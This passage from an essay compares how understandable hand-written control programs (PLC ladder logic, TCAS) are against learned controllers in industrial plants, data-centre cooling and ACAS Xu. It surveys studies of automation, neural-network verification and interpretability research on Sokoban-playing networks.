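Operators also need to notice when automation is wrong, and a visible rule may not help them do so. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The simplest version of the model used only the number of bathrooms $B$ and the floor area $S$ in square feet:

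$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000\,B + 1{,}000\,S - 260{,}000$$

Some participants saw this formula, while others saw only its predictions. Two other groups worked with an eight-input version that gave almost the same predictions, and only one of those groups could see the formula. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

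People who saw the short formula were much better at guessing its predictions. In the first experiment, their advantage over the other groups was about 0.9 standard deviations, judging from the test statistics. But they did not follow the model any more closely than the other groups did when it was right, even though following it would have improved their estimates.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 came from the second and third bathrooms. Participants who could see that each bathroom added $350,000 stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not see how the model worked, even though they were better placed to notice the error. The difference was fairly small, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

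This harm did not appear in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suggest that the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment. A control-room screen full of ladder logic might distract an operator from the pump in the same way, though these experiments did not involve operating equipment.

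A readable formula was still useful to the researchers. They chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the formula that it would go wrong there, and they note that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box. They had plenty of time and were looking for a weakness, like an engineer reviewing a program before anyone loads it into a PLC.

The formula was also a trained model, because a computer had fitted it to records of past sales. Training can therefore produce something people can read. The experiments compared a visible formula with a hidden one, so they provide little evidence about whether a written program is easier to understand than a neural network.

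### What pilots did not know about their autopilot

Airline pilots are a better comparison for control-room operators than online volunteers, since pilots train for months on the automation they use. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 pilots on the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a predecessor of the 737 MAX. The system steers the plane according to explicit rules that change with its mode. Fourteen of the pilots had flown the plane on regular services and averaged about 1,000 hours in such cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it.

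Each pilot flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and introduced faults. The experimenters asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most did badly on less common ones.

| Task or question | Correct answers from 20 pilots |
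|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name both main autothrottle messages during take-off | 5 |
| Give the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode once it is guiding the plane down | 3 |
| Explain how the system holds its speed in one type of descent | 9 |
| Explain the same for another type of descent | 8 |

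The answer to the take-off question depended on a very short rule. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttle levers forward to take-off power. From 64 knots, the pilot can move them by hand. A pilot who pulls the levers back at 40 knots must therefore also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen pilots left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

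Pilots also had trouble with rules that interact. Eight pilots switched on approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the plane did not descend. The approach rule and the altitude rule are each simple, but a pilot has to know both to predict what the plane will do, as with rungs 12 and 340 in the tank program.

The experimenters also cut off the radio signal guiding the plane down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some took several minutes to notice. As with the silent alarms in Ohio, the only sign of the fault was something missing. This part of the test involved noticing a fault, which pilots must do before they can diagnose it.

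Experience made a major difference on only three tasks. Sarter and Woods suspect that many pilots overestimated their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Others could recite facts about the system but could not apply them in flight, so a written exam might not have revealed the problem.

Sarter and Woods deliberately tested areas that their earlier work had identified as difficult, so these error rates do not describe the pilots' knowledge as a whole. The earlier work used a survey and observations of training, and it showed that pilots mastered standard operations but still had gaps in their knowledge after considerable experience. Sarter and Woods blamed the design of the displays for part of the difficulty. Even so, the simulator study is strong evidence that trained professionals can use a rule-based system every day without knowing some of its short,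 important rules.

### Why daily use does not teach the rare cases

Ten years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this might happen in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). She argues that operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they have trouble recalling knowledge they seldom use. Automation takes over the routine work that gave them this practice, but leaves them to step in when something unusual happens. They then need more skill than usual and have had less chance to acquire it.

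Bainbridge argues that classroom teaching cannot fully replace this practice, because people forget knowledge they have never applied. The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand, but the next generation will not have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training. Operators who had never filled the tank by hand could watch the pump work for ten years and learn almost nothing about DRY_TRIP.

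The pilots did well on the tasks they practised and badly on those they did not, which fits this argument. But the unusual tasks may have been inherently harder, so the study does not isolate the effect of practice. Bainbridge's argument applies equally to learned controllers, and a more capable controller could make the problem worse by leaving operators less to do.

Bainbridge also doubts that operators can check a computer's decisions as it makes them. Because a computer can follow fully specified rules faster than a person and use more measurements, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, not whether it is following its rules correctly. This weakens one of the main attractions of written rules, at least for complicated systems, though an operator with a stopwatch could still check the tank's 20-second delay.

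Where operators must check a computer's work in detail, Bainbridge recommends that it use methods and criteria they understand and work at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Engineers can write rules that meet these requirements. It is harder to see how they would make a large neural network meet them, so written rules keep an advantage here, but only when designers write them so that operators can follow them.

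### From volunteers to operators

The laboratory volunteers had easier conditions than most operators. Their rules were on the screen, their cases did not change while they were thinking, and the answer never depended on earlier events. Their situation was closer to that of an engineer reading the program on a laptop than that of an operator trying to work out why a pump is idle. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how often operators would be right. However, operators know their plant, whereas the volunteers answered questions about aliens, which Lage and colleagues chose so that nobody would have prior knowledge of the subject.

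The difference between routine and unusual tasks is more likely to carry over, because it also appeared among the pilots. Piltaver and colleagues' experts outperformed students most on the discovery questions, which suggests that expertise helps most when a task goes beyond following a rule. But as the pilots showed, experience of a system does not always produce this kind of expertise.

None of these experiments asked people to diagnose faults under both a written program and a neural network. A direct test could use a simulated waterworks with two controllers, one programmed and one learned, that run the pumps equally well. The experimenters would jam the float switch or close a valve and measure how long operators took to find the cause. Both groups of operators would need the same training and equally good displays, or the test would mostly measure differences in training and displays.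 The experimenters should also test maintenance engineers, with time to study each controller, because a readable formula helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find its weakness but did not help their participants notice it.

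## Which learned controllers run infrastructure now, and what do their operators see?

Some learned controllers already operate real equipment, including parts of a chemical plant, a refinery and a gas plant. Several use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, gets a score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a paper on deciding when such a controller is fit for use, reports that deployment in process control "remains rare".

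### Advice, targets and direct control

Companies use the phrase "AI control" for different arrangements. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes software that suggests a target to an operator, software that enters the target itself and leaves a PID loop to reach it, and software that moves the valve directly. The operator looks at every decision before it takes effect only in the first arrangement, and in the other two sees it afterwards, if at all.

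Model predictive control can look much the same from the control room, because it also chooses settings by predicting their effects, but its predictions usually come from a model that engineers build and maintain. In other projects, training only helps to set up an ordinary controller. According to the *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), many learning methods add to PID controllers instead of replacing them, for example by tuning their constants. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related idea in simulation, where a learning algorithm found good parameters and a simple PID controller applied them. An engineer could still understand how such a controller works, but might not know why training produced those parameters.

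### Systems in service

One of the longest records of direct control by a learned controller comes from a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report on a company manager's 2026 talk.

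Yokogawa's algorithm, FKDPP, learned the task on a simulator, which takes about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers checked the result against plant data and sent it back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. In early 2022 it controlled the valves directly for 35 days, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it a year later. By the time of the talk it had been in use for over four years.

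Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. The comparison is with manual control because conventional controllers had not managed the job. The learned controller therefore replaced the operators' judgement, which may never have been written down, rather than a readable program. FKDPP's full name, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, indicates a kernel method, which relies on measures of similarity between situations, so it may not be a neural network. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among its benefits but gives no example of an explanation.

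ENEOS Corporation, a different company in the same group, developed its own system with the AI firm Preferred Networks for the Kawasaki refinery. ENEOS reports that the system has run a butadiene extraction unit since January 2023 (ENEOS, 2023) and a crude oil distillation unit since January 2024 (ENEOS, 2024). The crude oil unit has 930 sensors (ENEOS, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*), and the system reportedly adjusts 13 valves at once (Indian Chemical News, *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation*, 2024).

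*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the Kawasaki design. The system was to learn from past plant data, keep its outputs within a safe range, and alert operators when conditions were outside the range of its training. The relay on Ohio's Sammis–Star line gave no such warning in 2003 when it responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit. The 2021 description predates both units' continuous operation, so the running system may differ.

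Yokogawa's algorithm also runs part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated controllers manage the unit that removes acid gases. The plant could process 2.5 billion cubic feet a day before its current expansion, according to JPT's *Aramco Awards $7.7 Billion in Contracts To Expand Fadhili Gas Processing Plant*. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports early savings of 10 to 15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% in power, with evaluation still under way.

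Google's data centre cooling, the best-known example, is harder to classify. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that began in 2016 by giving operators advice. The operators found the advice took too much effort to carry out, so Google let the system control the cooling directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is not predictive control. The classification matters less for opacity, because Gamble and Gao say that deep neural networks make the predictions behind each decision.

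| System | Status | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi distillation column | Direct control since 2022 | 40% less steam than manual control | Vendor and owner |
| Kawasaki refinery, two units | Continuous operation since 2023 and 2024 | More economical and efficient than manual control | Owner and developer |
| Fadhili gas plant, one unit | Commissioned by October 2025 | 10–15% less steam and amine, about 5% less power | Vendor |
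| Google data centres | Direct control in 2018 | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Owner and developer |
| Two commercial cooling plants | Three-month trials | 9% and 13% less energy than written rules | Developers and vendor |

The companies involved had a stake in all these results. The 2018 account of Google's system is not evidence that the system still runs in the same form.

The table contains no power grid, waterworks or traffic system. Even *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) draws some of its real-world cases from cooling and ventilation, including a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe. Operators of cooling plants and distillation columns usually have minutes to react. South Australia lost its link to Victoria less than a second after the last wind farms cut out, so success with cooling is little evidence of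 how a learned controller would perform during a grid fault.

### Inside one control loop

The two cooling trials are the best documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested at a university and at a building with shops and apartments. It controlled the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply cold water for air conditioning.

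Trane's existing controller followed written rules called the sequence of operations. It alternated with the learned controller, usually a day at a time, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, especially since Trane had already tuned the written rules.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER received 50 readings, such as temperatures, flows and whether each machine was on. It controlled 12 settings, including the temperature of each chiller's water (between 40 and 52°F at one site) and the number of pumps. It first generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed limits. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 other quantities that also had limits, such as the temperature of the supply water.

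The ten networks had the same structure but different random starting values, so they disagreed most where they had little data to go on. BCOOLER treated disagreement as risk. For a reading with an upper limit $u$, it kept a combination $a$ only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma_c$ is their standard deviation. Suppose the limit on the supply water is 45°F and two combinations both have an average prediction of 44.6°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, the first passes at 44.9 and the second fails at 45.2. BCOOLER then normally chose the remaining combination with the lowest value of $\mu_E + \sigma_E$, the same sum for energy use.

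Written software surrounded the networks:

| Part of the system | Written or learned? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the number of chillers | Written | Kept chillers from switching on and off too often |
| 59 limits on settings | Written | Ruled out combinations before any prediction |
| Ten neural networks | Learned | Predicted energy use and 24 limited quantities |
| 24 limits on readings | Written | Ruled out combinations based on the predictions |
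| Building system's safety checks | Written | Could change a setting on its way to the equipment |
| Sequence of operations | Written | Ran the plant whenever BCOOLER did not |

The sequence of operations had control by default. BCOOLER took over only after an operator at Trane, the building system's provider, flipped a switch. Control returned to the sequence automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce any settings, and the developers or Trane could also turn BCOOLER off. The handover latched, like DRY_TRIP in the tank program, so BCOOLER stayed off until somebody at Trane flipped the switch again.

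### What reached the operator

Luo and colleagues describe the switch but not the operator's screen. The settings were ordinary, like those in the sequence of operations, so an operator could presumably have read them on the usual display, but they would not have explained much on their own.

For example, one chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the temperature limit was 45°F. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. An operator who saw only the setting might have concluded that the controller was violating a safety limit. The correction was sensible, but recalibrating the chiller's sensor could have made it wrong, at least until BCOOLER learned from new data.

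BCOOLER also made 5% of its choices partly at random, from among the combinations that had passed the limits, to learn their effects. With a decision every five minutes, that is about 14 choices a day. The same readings could therefore lead to different settings on the same afternoon. The system retrained daily, so its typical response could also change from one day to the next. By contrast, a PLC timer set to 20 seconds stays there until somebody edits it. To explain one of BCOOLER's decisions later, an engineer would need the sensor readings, that day's networks and a record of whether the choice was exploratory.

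At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa's equipment list includes software for an operating screen and data recording, but the company does not say what the screen shows about the controller's decisions. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff say that operators telephoned a colleague several times during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and one employee says people can learn from its unexpected moves.

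These interviews are a customer testimonial on the vendor's website, though the vendor is unlikely to have invented the telephone calls. The interviews suggest that the operators came to trust the controller by watching it work, but they may still be unable to explain its choices. The six-month review period would have helped them predict its usual behaviour more than its behaviour in unusual conditions that didn't arise during the review.

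### One more possible cause

Suppose the water utility puts a learned controller above the tank's PLC program to run the pump when electricity is cheap. The operator sees a low tank and an idle pump. The controller may be waiting for a lower price, or it may have ordered the pump to start while DRY_TRIP keeps it off. A screen showing both the controller's command and the pump's actual state would let the operator tell which. But if DRY_TRIP is the cause, the operator still has to find rung 340, and the learned controller doesn't make that easier.

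The industrial systems have the same structure. At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits restrict the controller's outputs, and the existing alarms and interlocks remain active. The ENEOS Materials manager said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the Fadhili project also left the existing safety and interlock functions intact. Keeping these functions is good engineering, but any opacity they already had remains, and the learned controller adds its own.

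The written rules added to a learned controller can cause trouble too. Several times BCOOLER produced no settings because its limits contradicted one another. People had written all these limits within the same project but had not foreseen how they would interact. One limit combined six measurements and manager-defined values in a nested formula of minimums and maximums. The developers worked with Trane to find the conflicting limits, and they also relaxed some that had forbidden good choices.

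Preparing for BCOOLER also had a benefit, because it made the facility managers list all their operating limits precisely. They had never had to do this before, though they could recognise an unacceptable situation when they saw one. If they kept the list up to date, the buildings would have a record that many older plants lack, even if the neural networks were no longer used.

### Could one learned policy replace many rules?

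One reply, which has some merit, is that a learned controller could eventually make a plant easier to understand by replacing hundreds of tangled rules with a single policy. On the days it was in control, BCOOLER made most of the decisions that the sequence of operations would otherwise have made, and the Kawasaki system coordinates 13 valves. An owner who trusted such a controller completely could delete the old rules for choosing targets.

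None of these projects did that, as far as their published accounts show. BCOOLER needed the old sequence as a fallback and added 83 new limits. ENEOS Materials deliberately left PID and predictive control in place wherever they worked well, and used its learned controller for a task that people were doing by hand.

Tests that removed or replaced conventional layers give some reason for this caution. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* compares a learned controller with a rule-based one on a plant that supplies heat and power. In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a three-day run on the real plant, its operating costs were 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.3 for the rule-based controller. It also scored worse on security of supply, at 3.5 kelvin against 1.1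 (lower is better). Three days are too few to settle which controller is better, but they show that the simulated advantage did not fully carry over to the real plant.

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tested a language model as the supervisor of a simulated distillation plant. In one experiment, the researchers removed the predictive-control layer and let the language model set targets for the PID loops directly. The model completed all 50 runs without a failure, but handled disturbances worse than the same PID loops with fixed targets. This is only weak evidence against controllers trained for a specific plant, because a language model is not one. It does show that removing a conventional layer can reduce performance even when the plant keeps running.

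Operators lose practice with the old layers they keep as a fallback, a problem Bainbridge would recognise. At Yokkaichi, stopping the AI presumably means adjusting the two valves by hand again, which operators have had little reason to do since 2022. The cooling trials avoided this problem because the written rules ran the plant every other day. A plant that uses its learned controller continuously could schedule regular shifts without it and accept a somewhat higher steam bill on those days.

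## What can be read out of a trained controller?

BCOOLER's operators may have seen little more than its settings. But an engineer with a copy of a trained controller can feed it any input, record every number inside it, and change those numbers to see what happens. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test of how much this reveals, because engineers have done the same job with handwritten rules, a computer-calculated table of numbers, and neural networks trained to imitate such a table.

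### Rules that engineers wrote

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is mandatory on large airliners and cargo planes worldwide. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, if one becomes a threat, tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the main steps. The software extends both flight paths in a straight line to estimate how soon the planes will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are small, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilots take 5 seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more room between the planes, then the lowest vertical speed that keeps them far enough apart.

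An engineer can read a single TCAS rule much like a rung of ladder logic. One rule sets a flag named ZHIT if the altitude difference between the planes and the predicted vertical miss distance are both smaller than a threshold named ZTHR. Slides from the Federal Aviation Administration give this threshold as 850 or 1,200 feet for the first stage of warning.

The complete set of rules is much harder to follow. Version 7 alone made more than 300 separate changes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7* (1999). After two planes collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, engineers modified the rules again to deal with a pilot who does the opposite of what TCAS advises. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that TCAS contains "heuristic rules whose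 justification has been lost", and that a recent correction to one part had unexpected effects on others. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) quotes Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, as saying that only "a small set of people really understand the pseudocode", the structured text that specifies the rules.

These critics were all working on a replacement for TCAS, so they had a motive to stress its faults. But Lincoln Laboratory, which published the 2010 report, had spent decades developing TCAS and was well placed to know which reasons had been lost.

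### A table that nobody wrote

The replacement, ACAS X, starts from two things that engineers do write. One is a model of how planes and pilots are likely to move, and the other is a list of costs. In an example of Castle's, a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. A computer then calculates the expected cost of each possible advisory $a$ in each situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

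Here $c$ is the immediate cost of the advisory, and $P$ is the probability that the situation will be $s'$ at the next step. The program begins at the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one step at a time. This method is called dynamic programming.

Suppose the model estimates a 5% chance of a near collision if the system stays silent and a 0.5% chance if it tells the pilots to climb. Silence then has an expected penalty of 0.05. The climb has a penalty of 0.015, made up of 0.01 for the alert and 0.005 for the remaining risk, so the system tells the pilots to climb. With chances of 0.8% and 0.1%, the penalties would be 0.008 for silence and 0.011 for the climb, so the system would not alert. These probabilities are made up, but the real calculation works the same way. In the 2012 version, it took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced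 a table of about 300 megabytes.

No engineer chose any of the entries, so none has its own rationale the way a 20-second pump delay does. The only reason for any entry is that its advisory had the lowest expected cost, given the model and the costs. This improves on TCAS in one respect, because an engineer can change a cost, rerun the program and see which advisories change. But it explains little, because knowing that a climb scored 0.015 and silence 0.05 doesn't tell anyone which feature of the encounter mattered.

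Engineers got fuller explanations by plotting slices of a simplified table. One plot had a notch where the system delayed its alert even though the planes were at nearly the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Kochenderfer and colleagues explained in 2012 that it can be better to wait and see which plane ends up higher, because an early alert may be unnecessary or send the pilots the wrong way. People worked out this reason after the computer had found the rule.

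The costs can be questioned too, because, according to Castle, engineers adjust their relative sizes until the system behaves as they want. Flaws in the model also make the table less reliable. In simulations, ACAS X cut the risk of collision by 47% and the number of alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. But it gave 38% more alerts on approaches to parallel runways, because the model did not represent those approaches.

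### From table to network

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise left and right turns. Its table for turns covers 120 million situations, each defined by seven quantities such as distance, direction and speed. With five possible advisories for each situation, the table contains 600 million numbers. Its developers had already cut the table by a factor of 180 to reach this size, but at more than 2 gigabytes it was still too large for the computers on certified aircraft.

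Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table. The network had about 600,000 adjustable numbers, took up 2.4 megabytes and gave a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of situations. The researchers later split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the planes lose vertical separation. These ran about 50 times faster than the single network.

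| | TCAS II | ACAS Xu table | ACAS Xu networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Engineers wrote rules | Computer minimised expected cost | Training on the table |
| Size | Large body of rules, with over 300 changes in version 7 | 600 million numbers, over 2 GB | 45 networks, about 600,000 numbers, under 3 MB |
| Smallest readable part | A rule with named variables | The cost of one advisory in one situation | A weight with no evident meaning by itself |

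A network that gives a different advisory from the table is not necessarily wrong. The table uses the nearest situation it has stored, while a network's scores change smoothly between stored situations. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had about as many near collisions as the table (1.45 per 10,000 encounters, against 1.47 for the table), but they reversed their advice slightly more often.

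Julian and colleagues also tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes still disagreed with the table in more than 6% of situations. Nobody could read a tree that big, so choosing the network sacrificed very little readability.

### Proving one property

The networks are small enough for engineers to prove things about them. Each internal unit computes $\max(0, x)$, where $x$ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so it either outputs zero or passes $x$ on unchanged. If someone knows which units are passing their sums on, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve. But 300 units could have up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns.

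*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver that avoids checking most of these patterns. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a property the outputs should have, and the solver looks for a counterexample. It considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only when it cannot make progress otherwise. If it rules out every case, the property holds for every input in the range, including untested ones.

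One of their ten properties concerns a plane coming almost straight towards the drone:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other plane | Within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Its heading | Up to 2.4° from directly opposite, on one side |
| Drone's speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Other plane's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

In these conditions, "clear of conflict" must never get the best score. The solver proved this for all 42 networks that the property covers, with about 52,000 case splits and just under eight hours of computing in total. The property leaves out three networks for planes that will stay vertically separated for at least a minute. In that situation, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

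This result is stronger than any number of simulated flights could give, but it is narrow. The planes are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will cover the remaining 1,800 feet in under a second. The proof shows that the networks do not classify this situation as safe, but it doesn't show that they issued a warning in time.

The other properties had mixed results. The solver found an input for which one network broke a rule about large vertical separations, confirming a fault also seen in simulations. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and their own expectation had been wrong. The solver ran out of time on one property, which covered nearly every distance, direction and speed.

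Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advice avoids collisions. That proof would also require a model of how the planes move. Their solver used rounded arithmetic, so even its completed proofs were not fully guaranteed. A proof also covers only the property that someone chose to check. An engineer might get a definite answer about whether a learned controller can ever run the tank's pump dry, but only if they know about dry running and think to check for it.

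### Verification by 2026

Verification now has an annual competition with common file formats and hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of test problems. The seventh competition again compared the tools' speed and ability to handle larger problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Researchers are also trying to spread verification across many processors, as developers do when they train large language models (for example, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026).

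The ACAS Xu networks are still a useful benchmark for verifying controllers, and *MUC-G4* (2025) used all 45. Each has 300 units and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Whether verification works depends on the range of inputs as well as the network's size. Katz and colleagues' solver took an average of 11 minutes per network to check the head-on property, but it failed on a network of the same size when the input range was nearly unlimited. BCOOLER had ten times as many inputs as one of these networks, so a proof covering all its operating conditions would probably be much harder.

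### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

A proof establishes what a network will or won't do, but not how it does it. Researchers have made more progress on that question with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by trial and error, with rewards for getting boxes onto targets, and nobody programmed them to plan ahead.

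Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to look for plans. A probe is a simple formula for predicting something from the numbers inside a network. Here the probes used the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square of the board to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, so the network had already computed something about its future moves.

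That is not enough to show that the network uses this information. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that a probe can find a property that plays no part in the network's behaviour. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's internal numbers so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and, at the start of the long route, would read that route's first step.

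The player switched to the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. When the researchers did the same with the routes of boxes, they succeeded in 56 to 81% of attempts. Random changes of similar size worked in at most 34%. This is good evidence that the network's plans guide its moves, although the plans for boxes were harder to control.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read more out of another network of the same design. It has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected all of them by hand and found that many could be read without a probe. For example, a high number for a square in channel L1H17 means that a box on that square will soon move down.

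They tested the labels by editing channels to force a different move, in 10,000 situations:

| What the channels represent | Number | Edits that produced the intended move |
|---|---|---|
| The next move | 8 | 99% or more |
| Future paths of boxes | 20 | 86% |
| Future paths of the player | 10 | 53% |
| Several directions combined | 29 | Not listed |
| Positions of targets, boxes and player | 8 | Not listed |
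| No label found | 21 | Not listed |

The player's path channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The researchers also traced how the network builds a plan. Some weights start paths at the boxes and targets, and others extend them square by square from both ends. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. To test this account, the researchers made the numbers at some walls positive, and the network planned a route through a wall. When they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

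### How much of the behaviour does this explain?

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of the 96 channels, or 78%, but some channels matter more than others, so no single percentage shows how much of the network can be read. When they erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The path channels clearly hold most of the long-term plan, but the other 37 also contribute to the network's success, and 21 of them have no label.

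The labels are also approximate. A simple formula based on what the labels refer to, such as the positions of boxes and their later moves, had a correlation of only 66% with the box-path channels. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because the formula ignored how plans develop and which ones the network rejects. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

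Sokoban may still be an unusually favourable case. It takes place on a grid, and the network's design gives each channel one number for every square, so the researchers could lay a channel over the board and look for paths. A network that controls a distillation column has no such board. Sokoban also has exact rules and no faulty sensors. These studies show that people can understand a good part of a trained controller, but other controllers may be harder to understand.

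### L1H17 and M14.2

A PLC program can have meaningful variable names, such as DRY_TRIP, which a network lacks. But a program read back from an old controller may call the same variable M14.2, which is no more informative than the network's L1H17. Engineers recover the meaning of M14.2 by tracing it back to sensors, much as the Sokoban researchers traced the weights that feed L1H17 back to the picture of the board. Both can also run a copy, log every value and change one variable at a time. The network's owner may even be better placed to do this than a utility whose only copy of a program is running the pumps.

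An engineer facing an unknown memory location can usually assume that it once had a purpose. A programmer gave M14.2 its job, and an engineer who works out that it protects the pump has fully explained it. Training produced weights that worked without anyone choosing a job for L1H17, and "a box will move down" is a good description of most of what that channel does. The 21 unlabelled channels may have no short description at all, though better tools or more patience might produce one.

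The connections differ too. Two rungs write to M14.2, while L1H17 depends on four separate sums, each over a nine-square patch in each of 96 channels. That comes to about 3,500 weights for one channel, and no single weight determines the result.

The contrast is weaker for badly written programs, such as the conveyor software Fischer studied, which had a tangle of flag variables. A programmer can also use one memory location for two unrelated purposes. Even when a name survives, it may not reveal the reason for a design choice. A reader of the TCAS rules can still see the name ZTHR, but cannot tell from it why the threshold is 850 feet.

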